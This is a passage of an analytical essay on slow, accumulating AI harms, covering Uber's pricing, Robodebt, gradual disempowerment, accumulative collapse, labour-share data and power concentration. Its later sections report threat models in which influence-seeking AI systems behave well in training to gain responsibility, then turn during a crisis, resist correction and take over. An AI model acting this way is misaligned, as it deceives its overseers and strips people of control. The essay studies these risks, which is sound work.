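To test whether drivers' experience had lost its value, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in the next. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and a score below 0 is worse than guessing the average every time. Models trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but models trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. Models trained on 2023 then scored 0.89 on 2024, so drivers could in principle learn the new pattern. The change may also have been less abrupt than Binns and colleagues suggest, because a model trained on trips from as far back as 2017 scored 0.79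 on 2023.

The study can't show how much of the fall in pay came from dynamic pricing, because passenger demand and the number of drivers were also changing. The drivers had volunteered through a group that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 UK drivers. But the new pricing directly caused the wide variation in Uber's share.

People also disagree about how personal the predictions are. Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive telling investors about "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences and behaviour. A campaign group has since brought a legal claim in Amsterdam concerning about 241,000 drivers. Uber denies adjusting the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’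 AI algorithm*. Even if that is true, the loop may still work through the behaviour of drivers as a group, as in the invented example.

### How Robodebt changed a welfare system

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt, which involved no machine learning, to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. A program divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, equally among the 26 fortnights of the year. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported, and if they couldn't, the government demanded money back.

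A student might spend half the year on benefits with no job, then earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. That adds up to A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The student would have truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the program would infer A$1,000 of unreported income in each of those 13 fortnights. An expert who wrote a report for the later public inquiry explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unreliable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

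The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It wrongly collected more than A$750 million, according to The New Daily (2023). In June 2026 a court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it had wrongly collected. The article also reports that some victims went without food or died by suicide because of the scheme.

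Before Robodebt, officials averaged incomes only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. The public inquiry, in a passage reposted by Self-Employed Australia, explained that the new program averaged them automatically whenever someone failed to supply other evidence that the agency accepted. The predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the people the government suspected had to establish the facts themselves, and the government was pursuing overpayments from as far back as 2010. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

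Robodebt fits the loop only partly. Its averaging formula never changed in response to what people did, but the scheme counted a missing reply against the person, so anyone who didn't understand the letter, or never saw it, helped to confirm the debt.

Robodebt is also an imperfect example of unintended harm. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled colleagues in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for ministers. It found that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. That year the Ombudsman found the scheme consistent with the law, and it ran for more than two years longer. The program did damage without having a hostile goal, but human deception may have helped it start and continue. Robodebt is a clearer example of how simple arithmetic can change the way a state treats hundreds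 of thousands of people once officials no longer check the results.

### Who holds this view

Some of the people most worried about present-day algorithms think AI safety is a single problem whose first instances are already here. In *Le fabuleux chantier* (2019), a book about making AI reliably beneficial, the computer scientists Lê Nguyên Hoang and El Mahdi El Mhamdi argue that recommender systems such as YouTube's are an urgent alignment problem, because these systems already influence what billions of people watch and believe.

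In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) also sees a single problem, placing the dangers on a spectrum by how capable AI would have to be to cause them. Current systems are enough for some harms, such as students not learning because they rely on language models. Mass unemployment would require more capable systems, and human extinction far more capable ones. Carlini considers the harms in the middle more likely than extinction and still exceptionally bad, so his essay supports treating the problems as connected more than it supports putting today's harms first.

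Carlini is mainly concerned that AI makes harmful work cheap. A government that wanted to follow a dissident in 1900 needed a team of people, and any of them might have refused or told a newspaper. A language model would cost far less and, he argues, would never refuse. He also expects companies to use models for jobs they can't do well, and thinks this could plausibly cause a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people. That is only a few dollars each, so most victims would have little reason to complain.

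Others reject the superintelligence framing. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *What Worries Me About AI* (2018) that the danger lay in companies and governments using AI to manipulate people. A social media company can measure what its users do and control what they see, so it can adjust what it shows them to change their behaviour. On his website, Chollet sums up the essay's advice to developers as "Don't use AI as a tool to manipulate your users", and urges them to give users AI that increases their control over their own lives.

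Chollet had argued in an earlier essay that an intelligence explosion through recursive self-improvement is impossible. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he pointed out that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found some valuable criticism in the essay but thought its main argument poor, partly because people like Newton and von Neumann achieved extraordinary things with extraordinary minds. METR's finding that AI is speeding up its own development at Anthropic makes Chollet's claim harder to defend. But his worry about manipulation would remain even if superintelligence arrived next year.

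Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* rejects the extinction framing for another reason. It argues that a very capable AI would need people to maintain its servers, so it would gain more from making people dependent than from killing them, an outcome the article calls "human domestication" and considers likelier. This reasoning holds only while machines can't do the maintenance themselves, and the article expects AI to produce robots for kitchens and warehouses. It also opposes pausing AI development, so not everyone who worries most about gradual change wants stricter control of AI.

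Two influential books make the case without relying on any view about superintelligence. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argues that technology companies collect far more data about behaviour than they need to run their services, and use it to make predictions that they sell. Since the surest way to predict what people will do is to steer them, the companies have a reason to shape behaviour as well as observe it. In this account, the loop has a commercial motive and is caused by a business model.

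In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger ask when technology leads people to behave like simple machines. One of their examples is the online contract. Nobody has time to read every set of terms, so it is sensible to click "I agree" immediately. But doing this thousands of times trains people to make agreements without thinking. Frischmann and Selinger worry that people will lose the ability to deliberate, even when no single contract does any damage.

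### The argument for putting it first

People who want this problem to take priority argue first that its harms are certain, because some, such as Robodebt, have already happened. The risk from power-seeking AI is still an estimate, which Carlsmith reached by multiplying the probabilities of six uncertain premises. Researchers can measure a driver's pay before and after an algorithm changes, and a court can examine a debt notice.

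Proponents also argue that people already know how to address much of the harm. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including measures that require no scientific breakthrough, such as a clear way for people to have automated decisions reviewed, publication of the rules behind those decisions, and a body to audit them.

Regulators have begun to act on automated management as well. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator CNIL, reports that in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts with no human involved. Uber says it will appeal. The case began with a complaint CNIL received in 2020, so the fine took six years even though the remedy was known.

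In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted the first global standard for work on digital platforms. Eurofound (2026) explains that the standard requires transparency and a way to have automated decisions reviewed, though it binds only the countries that ratify it. It could affect many people, since the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre cites a World Bank estimate of 154 million to 435 million app-based gig workers.

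The last part of the argument is that voters, officials and engineers will have to make decisions about later AI, and judge warnings about superintelligence, using the news, schools and public institutions they have. If algorithms are making those worse, even someone who cares only about superintelligence has a reason to deal with algorithmic reorganisation first. This challenges the case for treating superintelligence as the main problem, which assumes that slow harms leave people able to respond.

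The two cases support this last part least. Uber's pricing lowered many drivers' pay and Robodebt put people into debt, but neither is known to have damaged anyone's political judgement. Experiments on social media feeds are more relevant.

The certainty of present harms also does not show that they are the main safety problem, because a certain harm can be much smaller than a merely possible one. Some critics add that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms, but that would not show which danger is larger. The argument is a stronger case for governments to act on automated decisions now than for them to do so instead of preparing for superintelligence.

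### Whether markets and bureaucracies always did this

One objection is that none of these harms is new. Employers looked for the lowest wage workers would accept long before they had software, and welfare offices have always made mistakes and demanded paperwork.

Uber was able to cut its drivers' pay sharply without upfront algorithmic pricing. Sellers (2026), in *Your next performance management system might work like Uber*, reports on a study by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, who examined about 50,000 trips by three American drivers. The drivers had once kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar passengers paid. Their share fell to about 60 cents after Uber cut their pay ahead of its 2019 stock market listing, an ordinary business decision made three years before the new pricing software arrived. Uber's share has since passed half the fare in many US cities.

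Software did change how Uber could act on an old motive. When Uber took a fixed share of the fare, a higher fare meant higher pay for the driver. Dynamic pricing removed that link, and drivers can no longer see what each passenger paid. Sherman also compared 100 nearly identical trips by one driver and found that the insurance and operating costs Uber reported for them ranged from $13.75 to $50. The day, time and type of service did not explain the differences, but the fare and the driver's pay did. A driver would find it hard to bargain over a split when the reported costs behind it vary in this way.

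Automation had a similar effect in Robodebt. Officials had long used income averaging, but they had to decide when to apply it, which limited how many people a bad inference could affect.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that algorithms created the problem. It doesn't show that the problem is small, since an old kind of harm can become much worse when it becomes easier to inflict. If algorithmic reorganisation mostly extends the ordinary incentives of companies and governments, labour law and administrative law are natural places to start looking for remedies.

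### Whether change is the same as harm

The other objection is that people may simply be living differently. The Mercatus Center article itself warns about domestication, but it also points out that people have complained for centuries that new technology is pacifying, and that what counts as "dependency" is subjective. It compares AI to motorways, which destroyed some neighbourhoods but brought so many benefits that removing them is now difficult.

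To answer this, critics need a standard of harm that doesn't depend on dislike of the new arrangement. Robodebt was harmful by an obvious standard, because the government demanded money that people did not owe and broke its own law. The Uber case is more mixed. Most of the drivers in the study lost income and passengers paid more, but some drivers gained and passengers may have got cars more quickly. Uber argues that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips.

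People's acceptance of a change is weak evidence that it benefits them. One driver told Binns and colleagues that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". A person with few alternatives may accept a worse deal, and the software will record only the acceptance.

Changes in habits and tastes are harder to judge, as Frischmann and Selinger's example shows. Someone who clicks "I agree" without thinking may never lose money as a result and may be glad to save the time. To call this a harm, critics have to argue that the ability to deliberate is worth keeping even for people who don't miss it.

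## The case that slow change can itself end in catastrophe

Robodebt ended in a public inquiry and compensation, and a regulator has fined Uber. Cases like these suggest that people can repair slow harms, which is much of the reason for putting superintelligence first. There are three separate arguments that people could lose this ability. Society might lose the power to pursue anything it can't measure. Institutions might stop serving people once they no longer need people's work. Or many smaller harms might leave civilisation too weak to survive a shock. If any of these arguments is sound, slow change could be a safety problem even if "safety" means only preventing catastrophes.

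### Getting only what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow AI catastrophe in a society that had become extremely good at reaching measurable goals. He thought the usual picture, in which a malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong.

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many messages, record which ones work and keep using those. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can soon measure whether he decided well. Whoever helps him has to understand the question. Christiano says it is likewise easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well.

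Institutions already tend to choose the measurable goal in each pair. Machine learning strengthens this tendency because it can search through far more strategies than people can. The software in the invented ride-hailing example had data on which offers drivers accepted, but not on whether driving was still a decent job.

For a while, people notice when a proxy goes wrong and replace it. If the police lower the crime figures by discouraging complaints, a city can survey its residents instead. But a capable system told to improve the survey results might make residents feel safe without making them safer, because that is easier. As society grows more complex, people need automated systems to help find and fix such failures, and those systems also have to aim at something measurable. Christiano expects that millions of systems, each pursuing its own simple goal, would eventually resist attempts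 at large reforms.

People might never all agree that something had gone wrong. They would get richer for some time, and the early symptoms would look much like corporate lobbying or official corruption. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. In what Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people still talk about the future they want, but their reasoning has less and less effect on what happens.

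He also describes a sudden ending. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training, and a system seeking influence would perform well to gain more responsibility. Such systems might be useful for years. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, some would stop behaving as intended and others would follow. People could not rebuild afterwards because powerful systems with aims of their own would remain.

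This sudden ending is the classical AI safety problem with many systems instead of one. Christiano also expects the slow ending if people fail to solve intent alignment, so he presents it as another form that problem could take.

The slow story starts from a real tendency, which Uber's pricing and Robodebt's savings targets both illustrate. But Christiano does not show that people will fall permanently behind in fixing bad measures. They have been replacing bad measures for as long as they have used measures, and he gives no evidence about how quickly AI would make this harder. His conclusion depends on AI's trial and error becoming much more powerful than human reasoning about society, and no recommender system comes close to that.

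### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar ending by considering who does society's work. Their argument still applies if each AI does what its owner asks. It has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side explicitly, by acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
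3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

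A coffee drinker who boycotts a company for mistreating farmers is using explicit control. Implicit control operates without anyone intending it. The coffee trade needs farmers, drivers and baristas, so it has to pay them, and their wages let them buy coffee and everything else. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control gives people more influence than explicit control does, and that people underestimate it because no society has ever been without it.

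#### The economy

A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to a faster competitor that doesn't. Training a human expert takes years, whereas a company can copy an AI for the price of the computing power. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, but face few equivalent costs when they use AI.

Expectations could speed up the change. If people think AI will soon do a job, students have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to train people for it. Skilled workers then become scarcer, and companies need the AI sooner. As wages shrink as a share of income, strikes and boycotts become less effective, and businesses have less reason to make what ordinary people want to buy.

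#### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and works of art as things that spread or die out. Harmful ideas can spread widely, but they have always needed living people to carry them. A belief that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. This limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on much of a society's culture.

A cultural pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily. An early example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so accounts of Sydney ended up in the text on which companies trained later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting, though Sydney did little harm.

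#### The state

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so rulers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator depended on police who might refuse an order. AI could provide the revenue, the administration and the force. Citizens might still vote but have little effect on decisions that AI systems drafted and carried out, under laws too complicated for people to understand.

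Kulveit and colleagues find a partial precedent in states that live on oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. Norway complicates the example because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs people to run its hospitals, pay taxes and serve in its army. It shows that good institutions can survive one source of independent income, which is much easier than surviving when the state no longer needs human work.

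### How one failure spreads to others

An obvious reply is that these systems can correct one another. If companies replace workers, voters can tax the companies and share out the proceeds, and if AI damages culture, governments can regulate it.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that the same connections can also spread the damage. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both public policy and public attitudes. A correction can also move the problem somewhere else. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This makes up for lost wages, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If it stops listening to them, they no longer have the bargaining power that came from funding it.

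Nobody has to plan any of this. Companies already have a reason to oppose rules on AI, governments want to keep up with rival states, and some people in close relationships with chatbots want others to accept those relationships. Each of these groups can act reasonably and still reduce people's overall influence.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who assumes that checks and balances will work automatically. It doesn't show that they will fail, because the connections that can spread damage can also spread repairs. Whether voters and officials would act in time is a separate question about institutions.

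### Growing richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, but they control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich society.

A relative loss could go unnoticed because workers' incomes may still rise. In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units of output a year, workers receive 60 per cent of the income. AI then raises output tenfold while workers' share falls to 10 per cent, so their total income rises from 60 units to 100.

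| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Workers' share | 60% | 10% |
| Wage income | 60 | 100 |
| All other income | 40 | 900 |
| Wage income per unit of other income | 1.50 | 0.11 |

If prices and the number of workers stay the same, the average worker is two thirds better off. But businesses used to earn most of their money from people spending their wages, and now nine tenths of income comes from sources other than wages. If that money is spent mainly on data centres and machines, most of the economy will be devoted to producing them.

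The same economy could reach absolute disempowerment if prices rose. Suppose workers originally spent 30 of their 60 units on housing, food and energy. AI companies also need land and power, and their bids quadruple the price of these necessities. The same goods now cost 120 units, which workers can't afford even though their income has risen from 60 to 100.

Rising pay would not prove that workers were safe from this. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow while AI takes over the early tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

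They also give a cultural parallel for relative disempowerment. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors had, and some Indigenous cultures are more expressive than ever. Yet they have little influence over the states that surround them.

The arithmetic doesn't specify who receives the other 900 units. If most people own shares, or a government distributes the income widely, people can lose their wages but keep their spending power. If a few owners receive it, the result is power concentration, in which some humans have more influence than ever. Kulveit and colleagues think that even owners might hand over so many decisions to AI systems that the systems effectively controlled the money. That claim needs further argument, because an owner who delegates a decision can often take it back.

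### What has happened to wages and jobs

Kulveit and colleagues base their economic premise partly on labour's share of US output, which they report has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century.

That share no longer looks stable. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 53.0 per cent of the output of American non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. S&P Global (2026) reported in June that the share averaged 62.4 per cent in the 1980s and 55.5 per cent from the start of 2020. The exact level depends on the measure. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses one that covers the whole economy, and reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

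The timing makes AI an unlikely explanation for most of this decline. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) cites Barr, a Federal Reserve official, who dates its start to 2001. Haver Analytics, whose measure gives higher figures, finds that the labour share fell from 69 per cent in 2000 to 61 per cent in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. After adjusting for taxes on production and imports, it concludes that AI investment had not extended the decline by early 2026. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York report on its blog, Liberty Street Economics, that the share has moved since the pandemic much as it did around recessions before 2000.

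These figures weaken the historical premise but do not refute the argument. The share can fall for decades without advanced AI, so a new low is poor evidence that gradual disempowerment has begun. On the other hand, the recent figures show on a small scale how workers' pay can rise and still fall behind output. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent.

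Employment data are a more direct way to look for AI's effects. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records up to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. They found no widespread job losses. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6 per cent since November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

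Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15 per cent lower in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable difference.

The pattern is consistent with AI starting to replace junior staff. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Employment fell mainly where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it to support their own work. If companies stop training beginners, they may later have fewer experts to choose from, much as Kulveit and colleagues predict.

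However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when the analysis accounts for education. It is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment in national survey data for the summer of 2026. They found no significant increase among recent graduates compared with older graduates, or with young people who had no degree. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. The two American studies can both be right, since a graduate who fails to get a job as a programmer may find other work.

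In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. But companies that used AI heavily employed about as many people overall as other companies.

The evidence so far suggests that some careers have become harder to enter, possibly because of AI. Economies still depend on human labour, so nobody has yet observed what happens to institutions that no longer need it. Stable job figures do not show that this dependence will last, because AI has improved quickly and companies take time to reorganise around it.

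### How smaller harms could end in collapse

Kasirzadeh argues for an accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes many disruptions that are each survivable but together weaken the systems that help society absorb trouble. Eventually, some event causes a collapse from which people can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can change the planet.

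Her method is systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. It traces a catastrophe through four stages, which a financial crash can illustrate:

1. **Perturbation.** An automated trading program makes a small error and sells too much.
2. **Propagation.** Other programs detect the sale and respond, carrying the disturbance into other markets.
3. **Compounding.** Their sales push prices down, and lower prices cause more sales.
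4. **Transition.** Past some threshold, the market stops working normally, as a glass under growing pressure suddenly shatters.

In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligence starts the process, reaches almost every part of society, and gains power with no effective limit. In an accumulative catastrophe, many unrelated AI systems each disturb a few parts of society. These disturbances strengthen one another, and each leaves society less able to recover from the next. Kasirzadeh focuses on how this could happen between the economy, politics and the military.

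She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to agree on basic facts. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack infrastructure. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching.

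Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People who have stopped trusting official information do not cooperate with efforts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks fail under conditions they were not designed for. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

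In Kasirzadeh's account, the blackout sets off a catastrophic collapse only because of the damage that came before it. A society with reliable news, secure devices and a stable economy might have restored the power and recovered. She therefore thinks researchers shouldn't separate social harms from existential risk.

Kasirzadeh's example is less gradual than her hypothesis, though. She says a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but she uses a simultaneous attack on the electricity supply of three continents. The scenario also includes AI-designed pathogens and wars in which AI may play a part. An attack of that size might do terrible damage to a healthy society too. The scenario makes it plausible that earlier harms would worsen a disaster, but it doesn't establish that they could turn an otherwise manageable event into a permanent catastrophe.

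### Whether collapse would be permanent and predictable

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life everywhere.

The reply explains how a collapse could become global, but it explains less well why people could never recover. The pandemic is an awkward example because economies did revive. When the Roman Empire fell in the west, other societies carried on, whereas a global collapse might leave no unaffected neighbours. But survivors would still have books, tools and time. To count as an existential catastrophe, the collapse would have to kill nearly everyone or leave something in place that prevented rebuilding.

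In Christiano's sudden ending, AI systems with their own aims would remain and stop people from taking back control. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the only obstacles to recovery are war and the breakdown itself. She allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the accumulated harms end in a catastrophe that is not existential. That version is easier to defend, and it would still give governments a strong reason to act.

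She also answers the objection that the model is useless for assessing risk because nobody could track so many interacting harms. In her view, the complexity is an advantage, because a simple story like the paperclip machine leaves out how AI affects real societies. She proposes monitoring for early signs of instability and using computer simulations to refine the hypothesis.

This is reasonable as a research plan. Financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system without being able to predict each crisis. But Kasirzadeh does not say how much manipulation or unemployment would be critical, and she acknowledges that testing such models against historical data is a major challenge. Until someone identifies the thresholds, almost any harm could count as a step towards collapse, and the hypothesis is little help in deciding which harms to tackle first.

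### A stable world or a broken one

Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes many small changes that add up, but their outcomes are almost opposite. Gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, could end in a world where the electricity stays on and the economy grows, but people no longer decide anything important. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with blackouts and war.

The two endings call for different precautions. If a government made its automated power grid, police and tax system much harder to disrupt, the country would be more likely to survive the attack in Kasirzadeh's scenario. But if that government had stopped answering to its citizens, the same improvements would help it keep operating without them. Keeping human staff in important jobs might preserve people's influence, but it might also make some services slower or more expensive.

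The warning signs differ as well. Someone worried about collapse should look for growing fragility, such as more frequent cyberattacks or failures that spread from one service to another. Gradual disempowerment might produce fewer visible failures as it advanced, because AI would be running things competently. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring influence directly, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and whether elections still change policy.

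Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find. For the risk of a decisive catastrophe, she prefers central, international control of advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons. A network of monitors would suit gradual disempowerment only if the monitors could also act on what they found. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and states to gain so much from handing work to AI that limits on its influence would probably only delay disempowerment.

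### How much stronger AI would have to be

Each of the three arguments begins with something that already exists but depends on a further development. None of them implies that a ride-hailing app or a video feed could end civilisation by itself.

| Argument | What already exists | What would still have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: people can no longer steer society | Organisations that optimise clicks, margins or predicted savings | AI's trial and error outmatches human reasoning about society, including attempts to repair bad measures |
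| Kulveit and colleagues: institutions no longer need people | Automation of some decisions, and perhaps fewer openings for young workers | AI can replace people in nearly all work, including government and the making of culture |
| Kasirzadeh: society collapses after a shock | Deepfakes, surveillance, automated trading and cyberattacks | Harms build up faster than people repair them, and a shock causes damage that is impossible to reverse |

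Kasirzadeh's argument assumes the least progress in AI, since most of the elements it describes already exist in some form. Her scenario could in principle happen without any machine as capable as a person. The main uncertainty is how societies break down, which is a question for historians and social scientists as much as for AI researchers.

The argument of Kulveit and colleagues depends on a much larger advance in AI. AI would have to do most of what people do, eventually including physical work, at lower cost. No single system would need to be a superintelligence or seek power, but together the systems would be far more capable than a recommender system.

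Present cases such as Robodebt support only part of this argument. Taking staff out of the process weakened implicit control, because officials could no longer notice when a debt made no sense. The courts and the public inquiry still provided explicit control, though slowly. Kulveit and colleagues predict that these remedies would also weaken if governments stopped needing citizens, but Robodebt provides no evidence for or against that prediction.

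Today's algorithms could still worsen the later danger of gradual disempowerment. People who are used to automated decisions may object less when AI takes over more important ones, and an agency that has lost its experienced staff will find it harder to take back the work it automated. These links are plausible, but they don't make algorithmic reorganisation and gradual disempowerment the same process.

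The word "gradual" can also mislead. Kulveit and colleagues mean that no sudden jump in AI's abilities is necessary, and their argument doesn't require the change to take generations. If AI able to replace most workers arrives within ten years, schools, tax systems and governments will have to adapt in about the same time. Those AI systems would probably also be able to plan and to understand what power could achieve, the abilities that worried Carlsmith, so people might have to deal with both dangers at once.

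## The case that the slow problem is misalignment or concentrated power under another name

Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, requires AI that can do nearly everything people do. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power, doubts that it would be a separate danger even if such AI existed. He thinks the most convincing versions of the argument depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining control over everyone else. Davidson spent only a couple of days on the question and calls his notes very rough.

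He argues that the problem is either concentrated power or misalignment, depending on how well AI serves the people who own or govern it. If it serves them well, they keep their wealth and positions, because it can invest for them and warn them of threats. Most people may lose their influence, but some humans remain in control, so power is concentrated. If AI does not serve them well, and even presidents and chief executives lose control, then it is failing to do what they want, and the cause is misalignment.

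Davidson accepts that everyone could lose power even if developers had solved alignment, but he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He bases this ratio on his own judgement and has no data for it. One of the paper's authors replied that a danger can deserve attention even if it is less likely than the others, and Davidson agreed and qualified his summary.

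### Everyone, or everyone except a few

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described extreme power concentration as a small elite gaining de facto control over the world's political and economic decisions. The outcomes in this debate differ mainly in who is left making decisions.

| Outcome | Who makes the important decisions | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
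| Takeover by misaligned AI | AI systems | Pursues its own goals and resists correction |
| Power concentration | A few people | Does what those people want |
| Universal disempowerment | No human, or humans whose choices change very little | Disputed: it may follow instructions, or fall somewhat short of them, without seeking power |

Davidson has pointed out how similar an AI takeover is to a coup that uses AI. In a passage quoted in the 2026 essay *Extreme power concentration*, he describes the coup in three steps: people develop superhuman AI, a small group controls it, and it seizes power for that group. The same steps lead to an AI takeover if the AI is misaligned and seeks power for itself.

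In the slow version, nobody has to seize power, because owners and officials can let markets run while other people's work loses its value. Davidson grants that this route to concentrated power is importantly different from a coup, but he expects coups to concentrate power further and worries about them more. Hadshar thinks the gradual routes may be as dangerous.

This concession limits what the dilemma can prove. If Davidson is right, gradual disempowerment usually ends in an outcome researchers already worry about, but it still has its own cause. Safeguards against a coup, such as requiring several people to authorise the use of robot soldiers, would not stop wages from disappearing.

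It is also unclear how much the survival of a human elite would comfort anyone else. In the comments on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a review of the paper, one participant argued that humanity's potential would technically survive if a billionaire took over the Earth and killed almost everyone else, as long as AI still followed his orders. Another found this disgusting and thought such a life would terribly impoverish human values. They disagreed about what counts as an existential catastrophe.

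### Whether owners would keep their income

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages. But somebody has to receive the income that AI produces, and by default that will be the humans who own the companies, land and machines. Superhuman AI could invest the money for them. In the earlier example of an economy that grows tenfold while wages shrink, the income not paid as wages would go to these owners.

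Davidson thinks that if AI systems earned their own wages, competition would keep them poor. Suppose an AI worker earns £10 an hour and costs £2 an hour to run. Anyone can profit by starting another copy, so the number of copies grows until pay falls close to £2, leaving each AI almost nothing to save after its running costs. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

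A critic replied that the same reasoning would imply that companies can never grow, because competition pushes their revenue towards their costs. But some companies gain a lasting advantage and reinvest the surplus, and some AI systems might do the same. Davidson agreed that wages probably wouldn't fall to the limit, but expected them to come close.

Kulveit's main reply is that legal ownership can give people little security or control. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and people without wages would depend on that state even more. Money can also be collected in someone's name without that person controlling it. Britain's tax office collects revenue for "His Majesty", who has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends the money.

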